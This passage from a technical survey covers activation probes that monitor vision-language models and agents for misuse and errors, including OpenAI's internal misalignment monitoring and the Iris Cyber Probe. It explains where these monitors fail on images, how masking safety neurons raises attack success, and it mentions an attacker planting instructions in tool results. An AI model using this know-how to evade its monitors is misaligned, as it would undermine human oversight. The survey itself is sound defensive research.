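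Kramár and colleagues describe only text data (chat, code and questions about computer security), and they monitored only what users sent, not what the model wrote back. Their results therefore provide no evidence about images, though the failure on long prompts is a reason to expect trouble there. A photo can add hundreds of tokens to a request of a dozen words, and a probe trained only on text has had no chance to learn how to weight them.

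OpenAI also uses activation probes to look for misbehaviour by its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The order resembles Google's cascade, starting with the check that uses the least compute. The list provides no evidence that the probes work on screenshots or other images.

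### Labelling long agent traces by chunk

An agent may take hundreds of steps, only a few of them harmful, so scoring the prompt once isn't enough. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) present the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Beam-501B-A23B, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe produces a new score at every token of the model's input and output. A small recurrent network passes a fixed-size memory from each token to the next, so the score can depend on earlier messages, but the computation per token does not grow with the length of the trace. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

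The main change is to label parts of a conversation separately. Suppose a user asks for help stealing passwords, the agent refuses, the user rephrases the request, and the agent writes the code. A single label for the whole conversation would train the probe to classify the refusal as harmful too. Alfano and colleagues had a language model cut each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then worked through a fixed graph of policy questions about each chunk, using only the conversation up to that point. Where the judge's answer was uncertain, it moved on to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict. Unlabelled chunks stayed in the training data as context.

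A chunk can contain both a harmful tool call and the reasoning before it, so a probe that raises the alarm during the reasoning gets credit for being early. The training objective also avoids demanding a high score from every token in a harmful chunk. It weights each token's error by

$$\alpha_{c,t} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t}\left(\frac{s_t}{\eta}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the probe's current score for token $t$ of chunk $c$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\eta = 1$ and three tokens scoring 0, 0 and 3, the third gets 91% of the weight. In a harmful chunk, training mostly pushes that token higher. In a harmless chunk it pushes the same token down, which makes sense because that is the token most likely to cause a false alarm.

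Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks, many from an automated attacker that could also plant instructions in tool results. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in a validation set. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. It reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, although it needed an extra GPU. Part of its lead over Kimi K3 may exist because the same procedure labelled both the probe's training data and the test data.

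These traces are also text, consisting of messages, reasoning, code and tool results. For an agent that works from screenshots, someone would first have to decide what counts as a chunk of an image. Treating each screenshot as one chunk would be easiest, but it would recreate the problem with labelling whole conversations, because one harmful window could appear among many ordinary ones.

### When the harm is in the picture

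VLMs usually contain a language model that learned to refuse harmful requests in text, and the same internal mechanism might also respond to images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for such a shared mechanism in ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They use "neuron" to mean a single number inside one of the model's layers. A safety neuron is one whose activation helps cause a refusal.

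They first used a probe to compare harmful requests that the model had refused with harmless ones that it had answered, which narrowed about a million candidate neurons to around 2,000. During a harmful request, they then replaced each remaining neuron's value with its average over safe requests and measured how much the probability of starting a refusal fell. They kept only neurons with a clearly larger effect than 300 control neurons. Because models can compensate when one neuron is disabled, they fixed the neurons they had found at their safe-request averages and repeated the search, for three rounds in total.

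For text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search. For images, the same search found between 0 and 9 neurons, and disabling these changed refusals on new data by at most 6.3 points. In a separate analysis of hidden states, five linear directions were enough to capture text safety, while visual safety needed at least 50.

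The image search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe pictures, each with the same neutral request to list the steps for the activity shown, which keeps harmful text out of the input. Given a request of this type, models refused between 10% and 93% of harmful pictures, but between 61% and 100% of images that contained the harmful request as written words. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 58% of the former and 89% of the latter. Part of what looks like visual safety may therefore be text safety, triggered when the model reads the words in the picture.

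A linear probe fitted to text may not work well on images. It measures hidden states along one direction, so if harmful images differ from safe ones along 50 or more directions, the probe will probably miss many of the harmful images.

### Why text-derived signals can still help

Other researchers report that safety signals from text do transfer. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests that become harmful only when combined with an image. In one example, a user asks for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", and the photo shows a gun. In a pilot test, the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when words conveyed the danger, but to only 53.3% when the image did.

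Xiao and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between harmful text that the model refused and dangerous image-text requests that it didn't. Adding this vector made the model more likely to refuse the dangerous image-text requests, but at many layers it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless ones. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, the effect was much larger on dangerous requests. Xiao and colleagues then adjusted the vector, with penalties for disturbing harmless requests and for losing the effect on dangerous ones. The final vector therefore comes partly from image-text training data, so it isn't a pure case of transfer from text.

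*SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety neurons in models that accept text, images and audio, comes closer to contradicting Li and colleagues. It ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they contributed when the model processed harmful inputs, kept the top 3%, and removed those that were also in the top 3% for harmless inputs. It did this separately for text, text with images, and text with audio, then kept the neurons common to all three sets. Masking these shared neurons raised the average success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 29.1% to 45.2% in a Qwen model, and from 27.7% to 46.5% in a model called VITA. Masking the same number of random neurons changed the rate by about one point. Tripling the shared neurons' activations made attacks less successful. In the Qwen model, the success rate of attacks with text and images fell from 51.2% to 12.2%.

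The different ways of counting explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues count a neuron only if changing it alone has a measurable effect, whereas the *SafeNexus* set can include many neurons that matter only in combination. If a thousand neurons each contribute a little to refusing harmful pictures, Li and colleagues' method finds almost none of them, while the *SafeNexus* method could find most. The inputs also differed. The *SafeNexus* attacks always included text with the image or sound, so some of the shared neurons may respond to the words.

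Li and colleagues also found that disabling the text neurons reduced refusals no matter which image accompanied the request. Both results would make sense if harmful images and harmful text lead to refusals through some of the same late steps, but the images often fail to trigger those steps.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tests three VLMs on 60 pairs of images that differ only in a small region, such as a traffic light that is red in one and not in the other. Each pair comes with a request like "Can I cross now?". Another 57 pairs share an image but differ in one word of the request. The models were asked whether each combination was safe and, separately, about the changed detail. They judged 78 of the unsafe images to be safe, and in 61 of those cases they answered the question about the detail correctly.

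In activation patching, copying the early-layer hidden states of the changed region from the safe run into the unsafe one restored much of the "safe" verdict. In middle layers, copying the states of the text after the image had this effect, and in later layers, copying the state of the final token did. In these later layers, a single direction controlled the verdict for both image and text pairs. A direction computed only from image pairs changed the verdicts on text pairs, and vice versa. Removing the direction around these layers erased most of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts.

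So the model forms its verdict in the same place for images as for text, but information about a hazard in an image tends to get lost earlier, between the image tokens and the words that follow them. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues strengthened the attention from those words to the image tokens that pushed them most towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, compared with 18 for the best of four other methods.

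Visual safety can be spread over 50 directions while one direction is enough for steering, possibly because the model represents different kinds of visual danger in many directions before it reaches a verdict. Steering adds the missing signal directly to the hidden states, so it can work even when the model has failed to extract that signal from the picture. However, this explanation combines results from different models and tasks. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues explicitly asked for a safety judgement, whereas Li and colleagues measured refusals of ordinary requests, and a model may do better when asked to look for danger.

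The difference between steering and reading matters for a monitor. When a model detects a hazard but does not treat it as dangerous, the final token's activation moves too little along the shared direction, so a probe that reads this direction would also miss the hazard. The probe could work well on images the model already treats as dangerous, where it is least needed, and fail on the others.

### Why image tokens cannot reflect a later request

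One might try to avoid this loss by reading the image tokens directly, since they still contain the hazard. But VLMs commonly place the image before the request, and their language models let each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In terms of the attention weights defined earlier,

$$A_{t,t'} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } t' > t$$

If the image occupies positions 1 to 256 and the request occupies positions 257 to 270, no image token can receive information from the request at any layer. The image tokens' hidden states are therefore the same whether the user asks for a description of the photo or for help with something dangerous.

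Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested whether image-token states depend on the user's request in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. When the image came first, swapping the request while keeping the input the same length did not change those states at all. When the request came first, the states in deep layers did change. A probe on image tokens can therefore use information only about the scene, unless the relevant text comes before the image. To assess the scene and a request that follows it together, a probe has to read a later position, and Zhang and colleagues used the final token of the prompt.

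Token order also affects pooling. When a large photo comes before a short request, a probe that averages over both mostly averages image-token states that cannot depend on the request. In an agent, the task usually comes before the screenshots, so their image tokens can reflect the task. A probe calibrated on one order may therefore not suit the other.

### When a probe needs only half of the input

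Even a probe at the final token may score well without using both the image and the request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photo of a dish. Asking how to serve it is harmful only if the food has spoiled, while asking for a description is always harmless. If every spoiled dish in the test comes with a harmful request, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting spoiled food alone.

Zhang and colleagues examined five public benchmarks and found that the image alone revealed much of the answer in each. In three of them, a simple classifier on colour statistics reached an AUC of 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00, without any VLM. In the other two, VSCBench and MSSBench, colour statistics helped little, but probes on the image tokens, which had no access to the request, reached an AUC of about 0.88 to 0.90 on new images.

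They next paired each of 198 photos with one harmless and one harmful request. Every photo had both labels, so a probe on the image alone could do no better than guess. But a probe could still predict the label from the text. With a plain grey image in place of the photo, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the corresponding probe with the real photo. Obvious danger words were not the only reason, since the grey-image probe reached 0.98 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 such words.

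Changing the request and checking whether the probe's decisions change also fails to show that the request improves those decisions. On the public benchmarks, replacing or swapping the requests flipped 6% to 32% of a fixed probe's decisions, but when Zhang and colleagues trained new probes without the request, these usually ranked the cases at least as well. The new wording had changed the final token's hidden state, which moved some scores across the threshold without making the decisions any better.

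Their solution is to test every combination of scene and request. Each group has two of each, and only one of the four combinations is unsafe.

| | Request to describe the dish | Request for help with serving it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

The probe passes a group if it gives the unsafe combination the highest score. A probe given only the image must score both requests about the spoiled dish the same. At best, these two tie for first place and the probe picks the right one half the time. A probe given only the request has the same problem with the two requests for serving advice, so neither probe can pass more than 50% of groups.

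AUC would be a much weaker test of the same data. An image-only probe can score the unsafe combination above both fresh-food cases and level with the spoiled dish that the user only wants described. Its AUC would then be (1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 5/6, or about 0.83, even though it doesn't use the request at all. Several of the hallucination detectors in the previous section have an AUC near that value.

Probes at the final token passed 95.8% of the balanced groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2. Information about both the scene and the request is therefore decodable, but this does not mean that the model had combined them into a judgement about danger. Zhang and colleagues also ran the image and the request through each model separately and trained a probe on the two concatenated hidden states, which passed 93.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% for SmolVLM2.

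A probe can pass this test by simple addition, even if the model never relates the two facts. If spoiled food scores one point and a request to serve it scores another, the four combinations score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the unsafe one ranks highest. The test therefore rules out a probe that reads only half of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence determined the model's answer.

Like Google's probes, these were attractive as a practical safety screen because they added only 0.36% to the time the model needed to process a prompt. On the public benchmarks, however, their recall fell when none of the test images had appeared in training. When Zhang and colleagues moved a probe from one benchmark to another, its AUC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.67. At the lower end of that range, a new threshold cannot fix the problem, because the probe no longer ranks dangerous inputs above harmless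 ones.

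## Predicting visual errors before the answer is written

A probe can also be trained to predict mistakes before the model answers. The pump assistant processes the gauge photo and the question before it writes anything, so its hidden states may indicate that it is about to misread the dial. A reliable warning would let the system decline to answer, pass the photo to a stronger model or search for more evidence. But a warning can be right for an uninteresting reason, for example because every model has trouble reading gauges.

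### HALP's three reading points

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on eight VLMs with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters, using 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks. About two-thirds of the questions are yes/no, such as whether an object is present. Others involve maths or optical illusions, or cannot be answered from the image. After each model had answered every question, GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers and flagged those that invented objects, contradicted the reference or were completely wrong. Its judgements matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200.

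Kogilathota and colleagues trained the probes to predict these flags from a single forward pass, before the model produced a token. Some probes read the average output of the vision encoder, before anything enters the language model. Others read the language model's hidden state at the last image token or at the last token of the question, with separate probes at five depths. The middle three columns below give the AUC for the encoder and for the language model's last layer.

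| Model | Vision encoder | Last image token | Last question token | Best result at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 | 0.935, question token, last layer |
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 | 0.937, question token, halfway |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 | 0.922, question token, three-quarters |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 | 0.931, question token, three-quarters |
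| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.905, question token, three-quarters |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 | 0.927, question token, three-quarters |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.926, question token, halfway |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.709, image token, halfway |

Probes on the question token work best in seven of the eight models, usually somewhat before the last layer. The exception is FastVLM, where none of the probes work well. Kogilathota and colleagues hypothesize that perceptual failures are detectable early in some models, in the encoder, and in others only after the model combines image and text.

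A probe adds less than 1% to the time needed to generate 100 tokens, but acting on its warnings would also block many correct answers. Gemma got about 11% of the questions wrong. At the best threshold, its probe caught 71% of these errors, and 57% of its warnings were right. In 1,000 questions, blocking every answer that triggered a warning would stop about 77 wrong answers and 57 correct ones. These figures are slightly optimistic because Kogilathota and colleagues chose the threshold on the test data.

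### How much the question alone reveals

The image again comes first in the token order that Kogilathota and colleagues describe, so the image tokens cannot reflect the question. The average AUC of about 0.69 at the encoder and at the image tokens therefore measures how well the image alone predicts an error. The average rises to 0.873 at the last question token, which can reflect both the image and the question. The improvement could come from how the model relates the question to the image, or from the question alone.

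Several results suggest that the probes' score depends partly on the type of question. Error rates ranged from about 6% in the easiest group of questions to 47% for questions about video and the order of events. Based on the published counts and rates, a detector that simply assigned each question the average error rate of its group, out of eight groups, would have an AUC of about 0.64. Within individual groups, the question-token probes' average AUC was at most 0.863, and only 0.456 for the small video group. No group reaches the overall 0.873, as one would expect if part of the overall score comes from telling the groups apart.

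The results from the shallowest probes are also suspect. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama and Phi4, probes on the question token reached an AUC of about 0.86 at the first depth, where the language model can have made little use of the picture.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured this effect in text models. They encoded each question with a separate model of 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier never saw LLaMA's hidden states, yet its AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. It could learn that LLaMA was weak in some subjects, or that a yes/no question is easier to get right by guessing.

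On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the question-only classifier reached 0.83 and a probe on LLaMA's hidden states reached 0.89. When Seo and colleagues used different subjects for training and testing, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70. So the hidden states contained some information about LLaMA's own knowledge, but much less than the original score suggested.

HALP's questions also mix subjects and formats, so a detector given only the question might well score in a similar range, but Kogilathota and colleagues did not test one. Even a crude version would help. For text models, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) includes a baseline that only counts the words in the question and its context.

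A probe might also succeed by detecting the answer the model is about to give. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) tested a hallucination probe only on questions whose correct answer was "no", and the probe averaged an AUC of 0.94 on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether objects are present in an image. A first-layer probe stayed near 0.50, so the signal arises later in the model. But every "yes" on these questions is an error, so a probe that only detected a coming "yes" would get a perfect score. The same problem could affect HALP if its models wrongly answer "yes" more often than they wrongly answer "no".

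### Turning down attention heads

VIB-Probe (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs while the model is writing and is also meant to prevent errors. At each token, it records the output of every attention head in every layer. LLaVA-v1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head produces 128 numbers, so each token yields 131,072. A small network compresses these into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers, and a linear classifier estimates the risk of an error from $z$.

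The compression is meant to discard whatever does not help to detect hallucinations. For each entry of $z$, the network produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and training draws a random value from that distribution. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(y,\hat p) + \beta \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2 - 1\right)$$

The first term, binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong predictions $\hat p$ of the label $y$. The second penalises the information each entry carries about the attention heads. An entry with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ on every input is just noise, so its penalty is zero. For $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$ the penalty is 2, multiplied by the small weight $\beta$. An entry therefore carries information only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Without the penalty, average precision for LLaVA-v1.5 on M-HalDetect,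 a set of annotated image descriptions, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Using only the last 16 layers reduced it to 0.66.

The next table gives AUCs averaged over four VLMs. DHCP, the strongest competitor, reads attention patterns instead of head outputs.

| Benchmark | VIB-Probe | DHCP | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (objects, yes/no) | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.939 |
| AMBER (mostly attributes and relations, yes/no) | 0.845 | 0.837 | 0.749 |
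| M-HalDetect (descriptions) | 0.867 | 0.848 | 0.784 |
| COCO (captions) | 0.750 | 0.730 | 0.718 |

These scores come from text that had already been written, so they are not forecasts. For POPE and AMBER, the researchers wrote a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question and read the attention heads at the last token of each answer. For COCO, LLaVA-v1.5 wrote all the captions, so for the other three models, VIB-Probe measured how each processed another model's text.

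To reduce hallucinations, VIB-Probe acts whenever the risk score $s$ for a token exceeds a threshold. It calculates the gradient $g$ of $s$ with respect to each head's output $o$, which shows how a small change in that output would change the risk. It then selects the 5% of heads with the largest absolute value of $g \cdot o$ and rescales their outputs by

$$\alpha = 1 - \lambda \max(0,\, g \cdot o)$$

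With $\lambda = 0.001$, the setting used, a head with $g \cdot o = 50$ keeps 95% of its output. A head that lowers the risk has a negative $g \cdot o$ and stays unchanged. The model then repeats the step and picks its token from the new probabilities.

On POPE, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.7% for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 84.1% to 88.2% for LLaVA-v1.6. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 59.3% to 44.9% for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 40.7% to 32.1% for LLaVA-v1.6. PAI, another method, which strengthens attention to the image, had slightly higher POPE accuracy on LLaVA-v1.5, at 84.0%.

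These figures are net changes, so it is unknown how many correct answers the intervention spoiled. A gain of 1.1 points, or 11 more correct answers per 1,000 questions, could come from correcting 11 answers and spoiling none, or from correcting 60 and spoiling 49. The caption scores count invented objects but not real objects that the model stopped mentioning, so a model that described images more cautiously would also score better. The study also did not turn down an equal number of random heads for comparison, which would help show whether the choice of heads matters.

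### Deciding whether to use retrieved images

A system can also respond to a likely error by retrieving information, but retrieval can itself cause errors. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked about a plant from the mint family. A reverse image search returned horehound, a similar-looking plant, and the model answered that the plant was "in the horehound family". Without the search results, it had correctly named the mint family.

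Their system, MMA-RAG, runs the VLM once with the original photo and once with a screenshot of the search results added. From each run, it takes a text hidden state from the final decoding step and an average over the image patches at a middle layer. A small classifier uses all four vectors to predict one of four outcomes, which are also the training labels. Du and colleagues tested two rules for turning the prediction into a decision.

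| Predicted answer without retrieval | Predicted answer with retrieval | Pessimistic rule | Optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Leave out | Use |
| Wrong | Right | Use | Use |
| Right | Wrong | Leave out | Leave out |
| Right | Right | Leave out | Use |

The pessimistic rule worked better on OK-VQA, whose questions require common knowledge about a picture, while the optimistic rule worked better on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, whose questions are about particular species, buildings and objects. MMA-RAG cannot skip the search, because its classifier needs hidden states from both runs to choose between them.

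The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as judged by another language model, when the VLM never used retrieval, always used it, or followed MMA-RAG.

| Model | InfoSeek | OK-VQA | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.9 / 23.3 / 23.9 | 58.5 / 62.2 / 62.4 | 14.1 / 19.8 / 20.0 |
| Idefics2 | 14.2 / 17.2 / 20.3 | 58.7 / 56.7 / 60.1 | 12.7 / 14.1 / 14.6 |
| Idefics3 | 8.5 / 17.5 / 18.1 | 46.0 / 56.6 / 58.3 | 6.3 / 12.5 / 12.6 |

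MMA-RAG beat constant retrieval in all nine comparisons, but by less than one point in six of them. The smallest gain, 0.1 points, is about three of 3,345 questions. A classifier can improve on constant retrieval only where retrieval would spoil a correct answer. Suppose retrieval corrects 150 of 1,000 answers, spoils 50, and leaves 400 right and 400 wrong. Always retrieving then gives 550 correct answers, and a perfect classifier gives 600. Du and colleagues likewise attribute their smallest gains to a low share of harmful results.

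In Idefics2, removing the visual features from the classifier lowered performance by 1.0 point on InfoSeek, 0.2 on OK-VQA and 0.4 on Encyclopedic-VQA. Most of the benefit therefore came from the text states, but these already contained information from the images. Testing a classifier given only the question would show whether MMA-RAG had mainly learned which types of question benefit from a search.

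### A hard question, a wrong answer or an ignored image

A blurred photo of the gauge is hard for any model to read. The pump assistant makes an error if it reports 5 bar when the needle points to 8. It ignores the photo if it would have given the same answer wherever the needle pointed. Either can happen without the other, since an assistant can look at the needle and misread the scale, or ignore the photo and guess correctly. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), for 2,190 of 4,751 visual questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes/no or multiple-choice questions.

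To predict that a model will ignore an image, researchers need labels based on its answers with and without the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) remove the image and call the original response mirage-like if the model still gives the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if it says it cannot answer. For training, they paired paraphrases of the same question about the same image that had received different labels, so a probe could learn little from the topic.

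On radiology questions, linear probes on hidden states from the run with the image predicted the label with 75% accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B and 72% in Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used only the words of the response reached 62% and 59%. A probe on the difference between hidden states with and without the image reached 97% and 96%, but the labels came from a similar comparison.

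Even these labels do not prove that the model ignored the image. If the assistant guesses 8 bar without the photo and answers 8 bar with it, it may still have used the needle in the second case. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the label as a proxy and their findings as correlational. A model can also encode what an image shows without using it in the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which two Qwen models gave a familiar count instead of the one in the picture. A probe could recover the correct count at a middle layer in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

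| Study | What the label records | What it can support | Score from the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogilathota and colleagues | The model's own answer was wrong | The model will err | Not measured; about 0.64 AUC from question groups |
| VIB-Probe on POPE and AMBER | An answer supplied by the researchers was wrong | This answer is wrong | 0.50 AUC, because each question has both labels |
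| Du and colleagues | Right or wrong, with and without retrieved images | Retrieval will help or harm | Not measured |
| Ben-Levi and colleagues | Same answer with and without the image | The model may be ignoring the image | Not measured; paired training limits it |

None of these labels measures difficulty directly, but HALP's data could, since eight models answered the same questions. A question that all eight got wrong is probably hard. If only Gemma got it wrong, the error is more informative about Gemma than about the question's difficulty. A stricter test would pair one question with many gauge photos, some that the model reads correctly and some that it misreads. A detector given only the question would then score 0.50. Showing that the model had ignored the needle would still require a test with edited photos.

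## When retrieved text crowds out the image

Retrieval can spoil a correct answer by returning the wrong document, as it did for the plant from the mint family, but it can also do so when it returns the right one. *The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, 2026) uses the term recorruption for cases where a VLM answers correctly from an image alone but abandons that answer after receiving accurate text. The pump assistant might read 8 bar from the gauge photo, but report 6 bar once the manual page with the printed limit is added to its input.

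### How often accurate text does harm

Jung and Wang tested two models in each of three domains. For chest X-rays, the models were given five radiology reports, one of which belonged to the X-ray, and described the main findings. For photos of people at work, the models read a gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to the profession and wrote a short story about the person. A story counted as correct if its pronouns matched the gender recorded for the photo. For satellite images, the models were given five Wikipedia paragraphs, one of them about the correct type of land use, and named the type shown.

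| Model and task | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, X-rays | 63.8% | 66.3% | 13.6% | 28.0% |
| CheXagent-8B, X-rays | 65.5% | 64.6% | 10.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, pronouns | 84.9% | 84.3% | 5.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B, pronouns | 90.2% | 90.9% | 2.6% | 31.1% |
| SkySenseGPT-7B, satellite | 68.9% | 65.7% | 24.8% | 44.7% |
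| EarthDial, satellite | 93.1% | 91.3% | 6.5% | 60.8% |

In the X-ray rows, the last two columns show the average credit lost or gained, because answers earn partial credit for each finding. In the other rows, they show shares of answers. SkySenseGPT classified 689 of 1,000 satellite images correctly without documents. With documents, it got about 171 of those wrong and about 139 others right. Overall accuracy fell in four of the six models.

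Only the pronoun task tests a single accurate document. In the other two tasks, four of the five passages described other patients or land types, so some of the spoiled answers may reflect ordinary confusion by irrelevant text. The pronoun task therefore gives the cleanest estimate, with 3% to 5% of correct answers spoiled. This may still be slightly high because any long addition to the prompt would probably change a few answers, and Jung and Wang do not report a control with unrelated text of the same length.

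### Attention mass and sharpness

To find the cause, Jung and Wang measured attention from the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word. Visual attention mass $M$ is the total weight on the set $V$ of image tokens. Sharpness $S$ is one minus the normalized entropy of those weights:

$$M = \sum_{i \in V} A_i, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i \in V} \hat{A}_i \ln \hat{A}_i}{\ln |V|}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i}{M}$$

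Sharpness is 1 if a single image token gets all the image attention and 0 if every image token gets the same amount.

Suppose the gauge photo has only four image tokens, with weights of 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to a mass of 0.20. Dividing each weight by the mass gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which have an entropy of 1.21. The maximum for four tokens is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the sharpness is 1 − 1.21/1.39 ≈ 0.13. After the manual page arrives, the weights are 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The mass has halved to 0.10, and the sharpness has dropped to about 0.01.

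A lower mass is unsurprising, because the document's tokens take a share of the attention. This alone would not change the sharpness, which would have stayed at 0.13 if the document had halved each of the original weights. A drop in sharpness means that attention within the image has also become more diffuse. Jung and Wang found drops in both mass and sharpness in MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL. But neither measure records which parts of the image receive the attention. Both would stay the same if the needle's weight of 0.10 were swapped with the weight of 0.02 on the wall behind the gauge.

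Jung and Wang report that the distributions of the two measures were statistically indistinguishable between successful and failed runs with documents, which is the most important result for monitoring. An alarm for low mass would therefore mostly detect that a document was present. In the pronoun task, the documents spoiled about 46 of every 1,000 Qwen2.5-VL answers, and about 843 were correct. If the distributions are the same, a threshold that catches 80% of the spoiled answers also flags 80% of the correct ones, giving about 37 useful warnings and 675 false alarms per 1,000 answers.

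This comparison covers one model, and Jung and Wang do not report a statistical test or an AUC for it. More detailed measures might do better, such as examining individual attention heads when sources conflict. The two measures here also stop at the first word, so they would miss attention shifting away from the image later in a long piece of reasoning.

### Does a correct answer still depend on the image?

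Jung and Wang conclude from the matching profiles that visual processing does not drive the successes either. In their account, the model copies from the end of the documents and is right when the answer happens to be there.

Two results support this. The wording of the X-ray answers overlapped fairly evenly with successive segments of the documents when the documents were left out of the input, but overlapped much more with the final segments when they were included. Accuracy was also highest when the correct evidence was in the last fifth of the text.

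This makes a bias towards the end plausible, but it doesn't show that most correct answers are coincidences. The prompt asked for the "primary impressions" of the X-ray, and radiology reports usually end with an impression, so even a model that had read everything might produce text resembling the end. The groups in the accuracy comparison also contain different X-rays. A cleaner test would keep the X-ray fixed, move the same report through all five positions, and check whether the answer changes.

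The bigger problem is that attention weights alone do not show how much the model uses what it attends to. An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which carries the content to be copied, and adds up the results. A weight of 0.02 on a value vector of length 50 therefore contributes a vector five times as long as a weight of 0.20 on a value vector of length 1. Image information can also reach the last token indirectly, through the words of the question, as hazard information did in the patching experiments by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues.

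The pronoun task itself counts against the conclusion. Jung and Wang compared successes and failures in Qwen2.5-VL, which they used only for this task. The Wikipedia texts were gender-neutral, so the model could not have copied the right pronoun from the end of the document or anywhere else in it, yet it was right 84% of the time. It may have guessed from the profession in some cases, and a run without the photo would show how often such guesses are right.

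Changing the picture would be a better test. If the documents stay the same and the pronouns change when a photo of a male drummer replaces one of a female drummer, the photo mattered, however little attention it received. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define a related measure for retrieved images:

$$U(c) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(Y \mid c, q) \,\Vert\, P(Y \mid q)\right)$$

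One measure of the effect of evidence $c$ is how much adding it changes the model's distribution over answers $Y$ to a question $q$. This measure has been used to choose which images to retrieve, estimated from a small model's judgment of whether each image is helpful. If $q$ included the retrieved documents and $c$ were the user's photo, the same formula could measure the photo's effect. Like the parametric score in ReDeEP, it gives only the size of the change, not whether the answer improved.

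### BAIR: restoring attention to the image

Jung and Wang also propose a training-free repair, Bottleneck Attention Intervention for Recovery (BAIR). It first runs the model on the image, instructions and question without the documents, and records the mass and sharpness at each attention head. It then runs the model with the documents and uses the recorded values as targets, changing the attention scores of the last prompt token before the softmax turns them into weights.

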